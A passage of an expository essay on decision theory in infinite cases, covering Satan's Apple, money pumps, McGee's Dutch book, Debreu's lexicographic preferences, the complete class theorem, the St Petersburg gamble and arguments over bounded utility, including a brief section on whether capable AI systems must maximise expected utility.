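Meacham argues that the principle has unwelcome effects in other disputes, including the one over Newcomb's problem. In that problem, you can take just one box, or take it along with a second box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the first box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Evidential decision theorists take only the first box and usually get the million. Causal decision theorists take both, since their choice cannot change the contents, and usually get $1,000. If getting rich is a sign of rationality, this favours the evidential theory.

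Causal decision theorists can answer that evidential decision theorists lose money in other cases. If both boxes are transparent, for example, both theories recommend taking both, and followers of either usually get only $1,000. But an evidential decision theorist who could bind herself before seeing inside would commit to taking one box, and would get the million. Under the Binding Principle, her loss in the transparent case therefore doesn't count against her theory. A causal decision theorist can't use this defense if the predictor acted before she was born, because no commitment of hers could affect the prediction. So the Binding Principle, which was meant to protect causal decision theory from Satan's Apple, strengthens the case for evidential decision theory.

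In another dispute, the Binding Principle rules out a criticism that causal decision theory seems to deserve. A tired traveller stands halfway between Aleppo and Damascus, an hour from each, and believes that Death has predicted which city they will be in and is waiting there. Jackals will eat anyone still in the desert at nightfall, which is five hours away. Each step towards Aleppo makes it more likely that Death is in Aleppo, so the traveller turns towards Damascus, and then turns back for the same reason. They wander for four hours before heading for the nearer city. A traveller who could bind themselves to one city would avoid this, so under the principle the wasted hours don't count against the theory.

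Meacham's more basic objection is that giving Eve the power to bind herself creates a different decision problem. Causal decision theory would serve her well in that problem, but that doesn't justify what it recommends in the original one. The defence would be fair if no theory could help an agent who cannot bind herself, but some can. Meacham's example is cohesive decision theory, under which agents should do what they would have bound themselves to do at the outset, given their initial beliefs. It allows Eve to take a million pieces and stop.

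Cohesive decision theory has problems of its own. It recommends that an alcoholic go to a bar even if they expect to give in and drink there, because the best plan is to go and not drink. It also permits Eve to stop but doesn't require her to. She has no best plan, so many plans have to count as acceptable, and for any piece there is an acceptable plan that includes taking it. If she acts on a different acceptable plan at each offer, she can still take them all. Meacham notes that the theories of Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen are stricter, since they can require Eve to stop if she has planned to.

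Bales defends causal decision theory without appealing to binding. Every sequence of choices in Satan's Apple leaves Eve worse off than some other sequence would have. If that makes a sequence irrational, then every sequence is irrational, and we can't blame causal decision theory in particular for leading her into one. A critic can reply that some sequences are much worse than others. Eve falls short of the supremum by about 0.001 if she stops after ten pieces, and by 10 if she takes them all.

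### Discontinuity at infinity and money pumps

*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* traces the trouble to discontinuity at infinity. Taking the first piece, the first two, the first three and so on is worth 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, approaching 1. But these selections converge to taking every piece, which is worth −9. Eve therefore prefers nothing to everything, one piece to nothing, two pieces to one, and so on through a sequence that converges to taking everything, where she began. Continuous utility would rule this out, because the limit of the values would have to equal the value of taking everything, but values that rise at every step from that starting point have a limit above it.

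Eve's preferences resemble a cycle closely enough to expose her to a money pump, although they contain no ordinary cycle. In the usual money pump, which Gustafsson (2022) explains, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A starts with A, trades it for C, trades C for B, and then pays a small sum to trade B for A. They end up with A again, but with less money. Gustafsson uses arguments of this kind to defend each axiom of expected utility theory.

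With Meacham's numbers, one could turn Eve into a money pump. She starts with every piece and a sentence of expulsion, together worth −9, and pays 1 to exchange them for no apple and no expulsion. She then adds the pieces back one at a time, paying a tenth of each piece's value. Each exchange improves her position. After all of them, she again has every piece and the sentence of expulsion, and she has paid 1.1.

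The paper examines whether binding or a better account of deliberation could explain where Eve goes wrong. Binding helps only agents who can bind themselves, so a rule against taking all the pieces can apply only to those agents if it is based on binding.

Eve might instead learn from her own behaviour, but this gives her a reason to stop only if she can't foresee that she will stop for that reason. Suppose she will either stop after some number of pieces or take them all. She initially gives taking them all a probability of 0.01, and assigns half of the rest to stopping after one piece, a quarter to stopping after two and so on. By the time she has taken ten pieces, the probability that she will take them all has risen to about 0.84, which gives her a strong reason to stop. But if she can foresee that she will stop for this reason, she should have given taking them all a probability of 0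 from the beginning, which removes the reason to stop.

In another approach, deliberative dynamics, an agent deliberates by repeatedly adjusting the probabilities of its own acts. Eve starts with a probability of taking each piece, given that she has taken all the earlier ones. She calculates whether taking or refusing it has the higher expected utility, raises or lowers the probability accordingly, and repeats this until the probabilities stop changing. If she has enough doubt that she will take later pieces, she is sure to stop somewhere, so taking the present piece looks safe and its probability rises. If she has very little doubt, she will probably take them all, and the probabilities of taking later pieces fall. The paper proves that the probabilities can stop changing only when every one of them is 0 or 1.

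Some of these resting points keep Eve in the Garden, but they can depend on a peculiarity of the adjustment rule. Suppose she is certain that she would take ten pieces and refuse both the eleventh and the twelfth. Taking the eleventh would then add 1/2,048 at no risk. The probability that she takes it stays at 0 only because the rule multiplies the current probability by a factor. If that probability had been one in a million, it would have grown.

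The paper concludes that if such solutions fail, money pump arguments are invalid, because Eve can be money-pumped although her preferences show no obvious defect. Arntzenius and colleagues likewise hold that Dutch book arguments have no force in infinite cases. A defender of money pump arguments could restrict them to pumps that take finitely many trades, such as Gustafsson's, which harms the agent in three. Eve is better off than she was at the start after any finite number of exchanges, and is harmed only if she makes them all.

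## Do the arguments for maximising expected utility survive?

A common argument that a rational agent must maximise expected utility uses money pumps. Schwarz, in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, divides it into two steps. First, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that an agent who does not maximise expected utility must violate one of a few conditions on preferences, such as that they contain no cycles. Second, an agent who violates one of these conditions will make some series of choices that leaves it worse off, for certain, than another series it could have made. Related arguments defend the theory's ingredients, which are probabilities for the states and a number for each outcome. These arguments hold in finite cases, but several of them fail in infinite ones.

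### Dutch books with finitely many bets

A credence is a degree of belief, measured from 0 to 1. The Dutch book argument is meant to show that credences should obey the rules of probability. *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism* (2018) gives it three premises. First, if you have credence p in a proposition, you should be willing to pay up to p dollars for a bet that returns $1 if the proposition is true. Second, if your credences break the rules of probability, there are bets at such prices that together guarantee a loss. Third, it is irrational to have credences that require you to buy bets when you would do better, whatever happens, by refusing them all. For example, if your credences are 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, you should be willing to pay 60 cents for a bet on rain and 50 cents for a bet on no rain. Exactly one of them will return $1, so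 you lose 10 cents whether or not it rains.

The Dutch book argument has force only if people who obey the rules are harder to exploit than people who break them. With finitely many bets they are, because the expectation of the package is the sum of the expectations of the bets, so favourable bets can't together lose money in every state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* states the additivity rule for only two propositions at a time, so the standard argument supports finite additivity and leaves countable additivity open.

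Even in the finite argument, the first premise is disputed and needs a defence. An agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain who used both to calculate expected utility would value the 60-cent bet on rain at 0.6 × 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.60 = −0.06 dollars, and would refuse it.

### McGee's book

Vann McGee's *An Airtight Dutch Book* (1999) describes a set of bets that guarantees a loss to someone whose credences satisfy the laws of probability. In Arntzenius and colleagues' version, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. Each dollar stands for one unit of utility, and a bet is void if neither of its conditions comes true.

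| Bet | You lose | You gain | Expected value | Expected value of all bets so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if tails never comes | $3 if tails first comes on toss 1 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| 2 | $4 if tails first comes on toss 1 | $9 if it first comes on toss 2 | $0.25 | $1.75 |
| 3 | $10 if tails first comes on toss 2 | $21 if it first comes on toss 3 | $0.125 | $1.875 |
| 4 | $22 if tails first comes on toss 3 | $45 if it first comes on toss 4 | $0.0625 | $1.9375 |

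The bets continue in the same way, with each gain twice the previous gain plus $3 and each loss $1 more than the previous gain. The first n bets together have an expected value of 2 − 1/2ⁿ dollars. But if you accept them all, you are certain to lose $1. If tails first comes on toss 3, for example, you win $21 on bet 3 and lose $22 on bet 4, and the other bets are void. If tails never comes, you lose $1 on bet 1.

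Together, the first ten bets lose $1 with probability 511/512, break even with probability 1/1,024, and win $3,069 with probability 1/1,024. Nearly all the outcomes are bad, but the rare prize makes up for them. Bet 11 turns that prize into a loss of $1 and offers a new prize of $6,141 at half the probability. Every finite package contains such a prize, but the complete package has none because a later bet cancels each one. In the grid of bets and states, the rows add up to 2 and the columns to −1.

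Neel Krishnaswami, a commenter on LessWrong, says the conditions for a book of this kind are that the agent has unbounded utility and gives positive probability to infinitely many states. If utility were bounded, the prizes would eventually be too small to compensate for the losses.

### Bets on a random integer

A second book uses only small stakes. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine that God will choose one of infinitely many planets, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that the archangel Gabriel thinks each is equally likely to be chosen. As in de Finetti's lottery, Gabriel's credence in any one planet must be 0 or infinitesimal (greater than 0 but smaller than every positive real number). For each planet n, Satan offers a bet in which Gabriel pays $2 if God chooses planet n and receives 1/2ⁿ dollars otherwise. Each bet looks favourable because Gabriel is almost certain to win it.

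If Gabriel accepts all the bets and God chooses planet 3, Gabriel loses $2 on bet 3 and wins $0.875 on the others, for a net loss of $1.125. Whichever planet God chooses, his net loss is more than $1, because his winnings always total less than $1.

Lopez-Wild's *Countable Dutch Book Arguments* shows how to construct a set of bets that guarantees a loss for anyone whose credences are finitely but not countably additive. Suppose someone is certain that one of infinitely many lottery tickets will win, but their credences in the individual tickets add up to only 0.4. They will pay $1 for a bet that returns $1 if any ticket wins. They will also sell a separate $1 bet on each ticket, for 40 cents in total. Whichever ticket wins, they collect $1 and pay out $1, so they lose 60 cents overall.

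### Must favourable bets make a favourable package?

Arntzenius and colleagues think the best case for treating a Dutch book as a sign of irrationality depends on the principle that anyone who judges each bet in a package favourable is committed to judging the whole package favourable. A person facing a Dutch book can also work out that the package is certain to lose money, so their judgements conflict. But Eve judges it favourable to take each piece of Satan's apple without being committed to judging it favourable to take them all. If the principle fails for infinitely many deals that involve no chance, there is no reason to trust it for infinitely many bets.

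On this view, infinite Dutch books don't show that utility must be bounded or that credences must be countably additive. Someone who can decide on all the offers at once should accept some large finite number of them, whether they are McGee's or Satan's. Someone who receives the offers one at a time and can't commit to a plan in advance is in Eve's position, and may lose without being irrational.

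Arntzenius and colleagues also give a positive reason to allow unbounded utility. Suppose Methuselah would pay a dollar for any nonzero chance of extending his life, however small, provided the extension is long enough. These preferences seem coherent, but no bounded utility function can represent them if he maximises expected utility.

McGee drew the opposite conclusion from the coin bets, that a rational agent's utility must be bounded. With infinitely many bets and unbounded utility, McGee wrote, "no rational plan of action is available". With bounds, the package principle does hold in many infinite cases. Suppose that credences are countably additive and that what you could win or lose on any finite part of the package never exceeds one fixed bound. By the dominated convergence theorem, a standard result about limits of averages, the expectation of the whole package is then the limit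 of the expectations of its finite parts. Each favourable bet raises those expectations, so the whole package is favourable too. So infinity alone doesn't make the principle fail, and the comparison with Eve is less damaging than it first appears.

Lopez-Wild uses this point to defend countable additivity. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew had argued that vulnerability to an infinite Dutch book can't be irrational, since even people with countably additive credences are vulnerable to McGee's bets. Lopez-Wild replies with a theorem of the statistician David Freedman. If one allows an infinite package of bets only when a single limit applies to the payoffs of all its finite parts, then countably additive credences are exactly the ones that escape a Dutch book. Lopez-Wild concludes that vulnerability to such a loss is irrational because the loss is avoidable.

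Lopez-Wild then replaces Freedman's limit on payoffs with a test of whether the expectations of the finite parts approach the expectation of the whole. This test seems to exclude too much, because the book against Gabriel fails it, although it passes Freedman's. By Gabriel's own credences, the first n of Satan's bets are worth almost exactly 1 − 1/2ⁿ dollars, which approaches $1, while all of them together are worth less than −$1. Even under Freedman's test, Gabriel can avoid the loss by stopping after a thousand bets, without changing any credence. The theorem shows that Gabriel can't safely accept every favourable bet, but a rational person may not need to be able to.

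Bounding utility doesn't fully solve the problem either. Arntzenius and colleagues divide each of McGee's bets among many people, so that nobody risks more than $1. For example, Bet 2 becomes four bets, each of which loses $1 or gains $2.25 and is worth about 6 cents. With infinitely many people, everyone makes a favourable bet for small stakes, but the group is still certain to lose $1, even if each person's utility is bounded.

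In *Trust in Bayes*, Yudkowsky also rejects McGee's conclusion. The essay uses a slightly different version of the bets, in which the value of the finite packages approaches 50 cents but the complete package loses $1. Since the value of the complete package isn't the limit of the finite values, Yudkowsky sees no reason why the right decision about it should be the limit of the right finite decisions. An agent may accept the first n bets for every n and still refuse to take them all. If the payoffs are adjusted so that the first n bets are worth exactly n dollars, choosing a package resembles the number-choosing game. Yudkowsky adds that a bounded utility function would misrepresent what many people care about. An agent with such a function would at some point prefer a 50% chance of a very large good to a 49.99% chance of an incomparably larger one.

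Krishnaswami objected that choosing by expected value works for a series of separate decisions only because their expectations add up, and that Yudkowsky was giving up this additivity. Yudkowsky's reply is adequate for an agent who chooses a whole package of bets at once. But if the bets come one at a time, an agent who maximises expected utility will accept each one, because each has a positive expected value. The agent must refuse one to keep the dollar, so the rule needs a supplement, such as the ability to commit in advance.

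Some packages have no expected value. The separate expectations of McGee's odd-numbered bets add up to about $1.67. But going through the outcomes toss by toss gives the sum 3/2 − 10/4 + 21/8 − 46/16 + …, whose running total swings between positive and negative without settling. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that there may be no answer to how such a package compares with others.

### Preferences that no utility function represents

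The theory also assumes that numbers can represent preferences. Suppose an agent can rank any two options, and its ranking is transitive, so that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. In a finite set, each option's utility can be the number of options ranked below it. In an infinite set that number may be infinite, but a weighted count still works if the set is countable. If the options are listed in any order, the kth option on the list can add 1/2ᵏ to the utility of every option the agent prefers to it. No option's utility then exceeds 1. If the agent prefers A to B, A's utility includes everything that counts towards B's, plus the weight of B itself, so A's utility is higher.

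For uncountable sets of options, *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information* (2014) cites a theorem of the economist Gérard Debreu. A utility function exists if and only if the set has a countable subset such that, whenever the agent prefers one option outside the subset to another, some member of the subset ranks strictly between them.

Debreu's example of a ranking without a utility function orders pairs of real numbers lexicographically, like words in a dictionary. It compares the first numbers, and uses the second only if the first are equal. Suppose that an agent compares medicines by safety and then by comfort, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It prefers (0.51, 0) to (0.5, 1), and (0.5, 1) to (0.5, 0). A utility function would have to leave a gap between the values of (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1), and a similar gap for every other level of safety. These gaps could not overlap, because everything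 at a higher level of safety is better than everything at a lower one. Each gap would contain a fraction, so there would be a different fraction for every real number between 0 and 1. That is impossible, because there are only countably many fractions. *Continuous Representations of Preferences by Means of Two Continuous Functions* (2024) uses the same ranking as an example that fails Debreu's kind of condition.

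If the agent rounds both scores to two decimal places, the utility function 200 × safety + comfort gives the right order, since one step in safety adds 2 and comfort can add at most 1. With three decimal places, the weight on safety must exceed 1,000, and the weight needed grows without limit as the rounding becomes finer.

No finite series of trades can turn this agent into a money pump, because it never accepts anything worse than what it has. Its preferences are unusual only in being discontinuous. It prefers medicines with comfort 0 and safety 0.51, 0.501, 0.5001 and so on to one with comfort 1 and safety 0.5, but it ranks their limit, with comfort 0 and safety 0.5, below that medicine. An agent can therefore avoid exploitation by any finite series of trades without having a utility function.

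### Undominated rules and priors

In Abraham Wald's statistical framework, a rule determines what to do after each possible observation, and its risk in a state is its expected loss if that state is true. One rule dominates another if its risk is never higher and is lower in at least one state. A prior assigns probabilities to the states before any observation, and a rule is optimal for a prior if no other rule has a lower average risk under it. According to the complete class theorem, if there are finitely many states and the agent may randomise, every undominated rule is optimal for some prior.

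Suppose there are two states and three basic rules. Rule A has a risk of 0 in state 1 and 4 in state 2, rule B has a risk of 1 in both, and rule C has a risk of 4 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. None dominates another. A is optimal if the probability of state 1 is at least 0.75, C if it is at most 0.25, and B if it is anywhere between. To prove the theorem in general, one plots each rule as a point whose coordinates are its risks. If rules can be randomised, the points fill a shape without dents. If a rule is undominated, no point in the shape is better in every state, so a straight line through the rule's point can separate the shape from the points that would be better. The slope of the line gives the prior. With more than two states, a flat surface replaces the line.

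With infinitely many states, the theorem can fail for the sample mean, one of the most familiar estimates in statistics. Suppose a scientist wants to estimate a quantity θ that could be any real number. A measurement x equals θ plus an error drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The loss is the squared difference between the estimate and θ. With a single measurement, the sample mean is just x, and its risk is 1 whatever θ is. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) gives it as a standard example of a rule that is undominated but not optimal for any prior.

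No prior with finite variance makes x the best estimate of θ under squared loss. The best estimate is the average of θ given x. If that average were always x, the average of xθ would equal the average of x². But the average of x given θ is θ, so the average of xθ also equals the average of θ². The average of (x − θ)², which is the average of x² − 2xθ + θ², would then be 0, but it is 1.

With a very wide prior, the optimal estimate is close to the sample mean. If the prior is a normal distribution centred on 0 with variance k², the optimal estimate is k²/(k² + 1) times x. For k = 3 this is 0.9x, with an average risk of 0.9, and for k = 10 it is about 0.99x, with an average risk of about 0.99. The sample mean is the limit of these estimates as k grows. Duanmu and Roy explain that, under certain conditions, every undominated rule is a limit of rules that are each optimal for some prior.

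But the priors themselves don't approach any ordinary prior. The probability that θ lies between −1 and 1 is about 68% for k = 1, 8% for k = 10 and 0.8% for k = 100. In the limit, every bounded range would have probability 0, although θ certainly lies in one of them. This is de Finetti's lottery again, with ranges in place of tickets. Statisticians can accept a prior that is only finitely additive, or an "improper" prior that spreads an infinite total weight evenly over the line, but they lose conglomerability either way.

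Limits of optimal rules can also be bad. Suppose the scientist measures several unrelated quantities and adds up the squared errors. Estimating each quantity by its own measurement is still a limit of optimal rules, but Charles Stein proved in 1956 that another rule dominates it when there are three or more quantities. The best-known improvement, which Willard James and Stein published in 1961, shrinks all the estimates towards 0 by an amount that depends on the data. If all of ten quantities are 0, it reduces the risk from 10 to 2.

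Wald restored the theorem by assuming compactness and a strong form of continuity. An example from Duanmu and Roy shows that compactness alone is not enough. A state is a number t from 0 to 1, and a coin lands heads with probability t, except that it always lands heads if t = 0. After seeing one toss, you estimate the probability of heads. Always answering 0 is undominated, because any other rule does worse when t is positive but small enough. Yet no prior makes it optimal, because the probability of heads is positive in every state, so its average under any prior is positive too.

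Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021) needed neither condition in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*. They proved that, if agents may randomise, a rule is undominated if and only if it is optimal, among the ordinary rules, for a prior that gives each state a positive weight. Some of these weights may be infinitesimal, so the prior need not be an ordinary probability distribution.

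### Must capable AI systems maximise expected utility?

Writers on AI safety have used these theorems to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. They argue that a system that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to follow strategies that some other available strategy dominates. They say a very capable system would avoid such strategies, so it should behave like an expected utility maximiser.

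Critics reply that the theorems assume more than that a system avoids dominated strategies. The dispute has centred on completeness, the assumption that the system prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. Suppose a system prefers a large apple to a small one but can't rank either against an orange. It might swap the large apple for the orange and then the orange for the small apple, ending up worse off. But it can avoid this without completing its preferences, by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up. Defenders answer that no plain summary of a theorem can list every assumption, and that completeness is a natural assumption about a system with goals. The main question is then whether capable systems will have complete preferences, which these theorems don't establish.

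The arguments for maximising expected utility differ in what they assume to be finite. The Dutch book argument allows any number of states but only finitely many bets. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem allows any number of outcomes, but each gamble can lead to only finitely many of them unless further axioms are added. Savage's theorem, which derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences, instead requires infinitely many states.

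The complete class theorem comes closest to the claim about AI, since it starts from undominated rules. Its basic form needs finitely many states. It also assumes that each result has a numerical loss and that losses are averaged over possible observations, so it can't show that an agent should evaluate risky prospects by their averages. With infinitely many actions, there may be no undominated rule to start from. Duanmu and Roy describe a problem in which the agent picks a number greater than 0 and no greater than 1, and its loss is that number. Halving any choice gives a smaller loss, so every option is dominated, and a system that refused dominated options could not act.

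Schwarz raises a difficulty that also arises in finite cases. If an agent may care about anything, a full description of an outcome may have to include how the agent reached it. For an agent that cares about promises, receiving $10 by breaking a promise is a different outcome from receiving $10 honestly. Money pumps require the same outcome to appear at several points in a series of choices, which may be impossible if outcomes are described this fully. Schwarz suggests testing decision rules on a simple agent that cares only about money, and inferring that expected utility is the simplest general rule that passes. This is an argument from plausibility rather than a theorem about all capable agents.

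Idealised AI systems that do maximise expected utility can also be vulnerable to infinite books. Solomonoff induction, an idealised mathematical method of prediction, gives positive probability to infinitely many hypotheses about the world. An agent that combined it with unbounded utility would meet Krishnaswami's two conditions, and could accept bets that each have positive expected value but together guarantee a loss.

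## Can outcomes be good without limit?

McGee's bets harm an agent with unbounded utility only if it accepts infinitely many of them, but a single gamble can also cause trouble for it. In the St Petersburg gamble, which Daniel Bernoulli discussed in 1738, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 units of utility if this takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three and so on. For every n, the chance of winning 2ⁿ units is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible prize adds 1/2ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1 to the expected utility, and 1 + 1 + 1 + … has no finite total.

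A version of the gamble that pays only if heads comes within n tosses is worth exactly n. The full gamble is better than any such version because it adds prizes and removes none. It is therefore better than a guaranteed 1,000, although it pays more than 1,000 only once in 512 plays on average. The same is true of any other finite amount, and since every prize is finite, the gamble is better than each of its own possible outcomes.

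The gamble also has no fair price, as Russell and Isaacs point out in *Infinite Prospects* (2020). Any finite price is too low. Anything worth more than every finite amount is too high a price, because the gamble is certain to pay a finite prize.

### Mixing finitely and infinitely many gambles

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms allow unbounded utility because they cover only mixtures of finitely many gambles. A mixture picks one of several gambles at random, with given probabilities, and plays it. Under their Independence axiom, if you prefer A to B, you also prefer a mixture of A and C to the same mixture of B and C. Applying the axiom repeatedly shows that a mixture improves when you replace any finite number of its gambles with better ones, but the axiom doesn't cover replacing infinitely many at once.

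Russell and Isaacs call the extended axiom Countable Independence. It applies to two mixtures of gambles, finite or infinite, that use the same probabilities. If each gamble in the first mixture is at least as good as its counterpart in the second, the first mixture is at least as good as the second. If some gamble with positive probability in the first is also strictly better than its counterpart, the first mixture is strictly better.

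This axiom implies that the St Petersburg gamble is better than itself. The gamble is a mixture of its prizes. Suppose you replace each prize with a fresh ticket for the same gamble. You prefer a ticket to every prize, so by the axiom the new mixture is better than the old one. But the new mixture always gives you a ticket, so it is the St Petersburg gamble again.

### A proof without utilities

One can derive a similar contradiction without assigning utilities. The proof uses a baseline outcome, "nothing", and an endless series of prizes A₁, A₂, A₃, .... It needs three assumptions. The first, antisymmetry, is that an agent never prefers X to Y and also Y to X, so it never prefers a gamble to itself. The second is that each prize is more than twice as good as the last, in the sense that the agent prefers an even chance of the next prize or nothing to the current prize for certain. It also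 prefers an even chance of A₁ or nothing to nothing for certain. The third, dominance, is that if every gamble in one mixture is worse than its counterpart in another, the whole mixture is worse, even if there are infinitely many gambles.

Suppose a gamble G gives nothing with probability 1/2, A₁ with probability 1/4, A₂ with probability 1/8 and so on, and we replace each result with something better.

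| Result in G | Probability | Better replacement | Resulting probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | Even chance of nothing or A₁ | 1/4 nothing, 1/4 A₁ |
| A₁ | 1/4 | Even chance of nothing or A₂ | 1/8 nothing, 1/8 A₂ |
| A₂ | 1/8 | Even chance of nothing or A₃ | 1/16 nothing, 1/16 A₃ |
| A₃ | 1/16 | Even chance of nothing or A₄ | 1/32 nothing, 1/32 A₄ |

The second assumption makes every replacement an improvement, so by dominance the new gamble is better than G. The new gamble yields nothing with probability 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2, A₁ with probability 1/4, A₂ with probability 1/8, and so on. These are the probabilities in G, so the new gamble is G. The agent therefore prefers G to itself, which contradicts antisymmetry.

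The proof doesn't assume that the agent can compare every pair of gambles or that its preferences are transitive, though Beckstead and Thomas's closely related argument does use transitivity. The proof also doesn't assume that numbers represent the agent's preferences, so a richer system of numbers can't avoid the contradiction.

If the prizes stop at A₃, the contradiction disappears. Let G give nothing with probability 1/2, A₁ with probability 1/4, and A₂ and A₃ with probability 1/8 each. No prize is better than A₃, so it stays. After the other replacements, the probability of nothing has fallen from 8/16 to 7/16 and the probability of A₃ has risen from 2/16 to 3/16. The new gamble is better than G, but it is a different gamble. With more prizes, less probability moves to the top prize, and with infinitely many there is no top prize.

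If outcomes can also be bad without limit, a weaker form of dominance leads to a contradiction. It requires only that if every gamble in a mixture is better than some fixed outcome, the mixture is too, and likewise for worse. Consider a gamble whose results are worth 1, −3, 9, −27, 81 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and so on. We can pair 1 with −3, 9 with −27, and so on. In each pair the good result is twice as likely as the bad one but only a third of its size, so the pairs average −1/3, −3, −27 and so on, and the gamble is worse than 0. But we can also leave 1 by itself and pair −3 with 9, −27 with 81, and so on. The averages are then 1, 1, 9, 81 and so on, so the gamble is better than 0.

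This is the same regrouping problem that arises in sums such as 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, but here it produces a conflict between preferences. This conflict is harder to accept than the one over G. To avoid it while still allowing unlimited goods and bads, an agent must sometimes refuse to rank a gamble above a fixed outcome even though the gamble is sure to turn out better.

### Certain regret

An agent that violates these principles can also behave strangely. Russell and Isaacs describe Lin, who values every dollar equally and owns a ticket for a St Petersburg gamble that pays in dollars. A stranger offers to swap it for $100 and a similar ticket that depends on a different coin. She goes to make the swap, because the trip costs only $50. When she arrives, she learns that the other ticket has won $16. She still doesn't know the result of her own ticket, which is worth more to her than any finite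 sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the other ticket had won, so she was certain to do better by staying at home.

If Lin can predict her own choices, she may pay to avoid information. Suppose the stranger will visit her, tell her what her ticket has won, and then let her swap it for the other ticket for $100. She knows that she will accept, whatever she hears. Before the visit, that swap looks like a waste of $100, so she would pay $50 to prevent the visit. She would also reject good advice. Before the original trip, she would rather commit to swapping than follow the advice of a friend who shares her preferences and has seen the stranger's result.

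Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. The principle applies to any partition into finitely or countably many possibilities, each with a positive probability. If one option is at least as good as another given each possibility, it must be at least as good overall, and strictly better overall if it is strictly better given at least one of them. Lin prefers her own ticket given any result for the stranger's, and she prefers the stranger's given any result for her own. The principle would therefore require her to prefer each ticket to the other overall, which is impossible.

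For finite partitions, this is essentially Savage's Sure-Thing Principle, a central axiom of standard decision theory. Russell and Isaacs argue that the usual reasons for accepting it, such as avoiding plans that are certain to do worse than another available one, apply equally to infinite partitions. Arntzenius and colleagues hold that an agent in an infinite case needn't choose its dominant options. Russell and Isaacs reply that this is reasonable when every plan is worse than some other, as in Satan's Apple, but that Lin has only three plans and none of them dominates staying at home. Arntzenius and colleagues could still say that Lin merely lacks control over her later self. But that defence would also excuse violations of the finite principle, so it doesn't justify treating infinite cases differently.

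### Bounded utility

A bound on utility blocks both proofs, because a sequence of prizes each worth more than twice the one before would eventually exceed it. If the bound is 100 and the first prize is worth 1, for example, the eighth would have to be worth more than 128.

Russell and Isaacs reject several other arguments for a bound. One appeals to the common intuition that it is foolish to pay a great deal for a tiny chance of an enormous prize, but intuitions about large numbers are unreliable. In one experiment, people were willing to pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 20,000. Another argument is that a bound is mathematically convenient, but convenience isn't evidence about what a rational agent may want. The best argument for a bound is that it protects an agent from predicaments like Lin's.

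If there is a limit to how good outcomes can be, large benefits can count for almost nothing. Goodsell (2023) shows this in *Unbounded Utility* with an example that develops an argument of McGee's. Suppose that n happy lives are worth n/(n + 1 billion), so that no number of lives is worth more than 1, and that giving a chocolate bar to the only person who ever lives adds 10⁻¹⁵. A coin toss determines whether the world contains just this person or 10²⁷ newborn babies, all but 10²⁵ of whom will die painlessly unless you save them. Before learning the result, you must choose between giving the chocolate bar if there is one person and saving the babies if there are many. Since 10²⁵ happy lives are already worth within 10⁻¹⁶ of the limit, saving the other babies adds less than 10⁻¹⁶. You should therefore choose the chocolate bar.

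The numbers would differ for other bounded functions, but each must reach a similar point if happy lives keep adding value. Goodsell considers the result ridiculous. Russell and Isaacs are also moved by examples of this kind, including Methuselah's apparently sensible wish for a longer life. They say they are "not sure what to think".

Russell and Isaacs add that Countable Independence allows one outcome to be infinitely better than another. Suppose Maggie prefers any chance of visiting an aquarium, however small, to a certain visit to a park, and uses the chance of the park only to break ties. For her, the aquarium is infinitely better than the park, but she satisfies the axiom. The axiom does exclude an endless series of gambles, each at least twice as good as the last. Maggie could therefore consider a third outcome infinitely better than the aquarium, but she couldn't have an endless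 series of outcomes, each infinitely better than the last. The axiom does allow an endless series in which each outcome is infinitely worse than the last. She would have one if she gave today's happiness absolute priority over tomorrow's, tomorrow's over the next day's, and so on. Russell and Isaacs find this asymmetry surprising and defend it only as a consequence of the axiom.

### Excluding the troublesome gambles

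Another response keeps utility unbounded but admits only gambles with a finite expected utility. A gamble that pays n with probability 1/2ⁿ has no upper limit on its prizes, but its expected utility is 2. Any finite mixture of admissible gambles also has a finite expected utility, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms require only finite mixtures. But the response has to exclude some infinite mixtures, including the St Petersburg gamble, even though it admits each of that gamble's prizes and any finite mixture of them.

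This restriction is hard to justify if someone could toss the coin and pay the prizes. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey answered that anyone who offers the St Petersburg gamble is lying, because nobody has an unlimited bank. Goodsell replies that the gamble's expected utility is infinite even if payment is uncertain, provided that the chance of payment doesn't shrink too quickly as the prize grows. For example, if the chance that the offerer pays a prize of 2ⁿ is 1/n, the expected utility is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite. If the chance is 1/n², the expected utility is about 1.64.

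Defenders of the restriction could hold that reasonable probabilities always fall fast enough to keep expected utility finite. This fails for some proposed priors. Peter de Blanc proved that expected utilities don't converge under the priors of Solomonoff induction if utility is computable and unbounded. The claim would also be a strong one about the world. If utility grows in proportion to the number of happy lives, it implies that the expected number of happy lives is finite whatever the agent does. Goodsell thinks it optimistic to draw such a conclusion from decision theory.

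Some philosophers try to exclude the gamble by arguing that you know the coin won't land tails a hundred times in a row, and that anything you know has probability 1. Only finitely many prizes would then be possible. Goodsell objects that seeing the coin land heads on the third toss should make you more certain that it won't land tails a hundred times in a row, which is impossible if the probability was already 1.

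### Comparing fewer gambles

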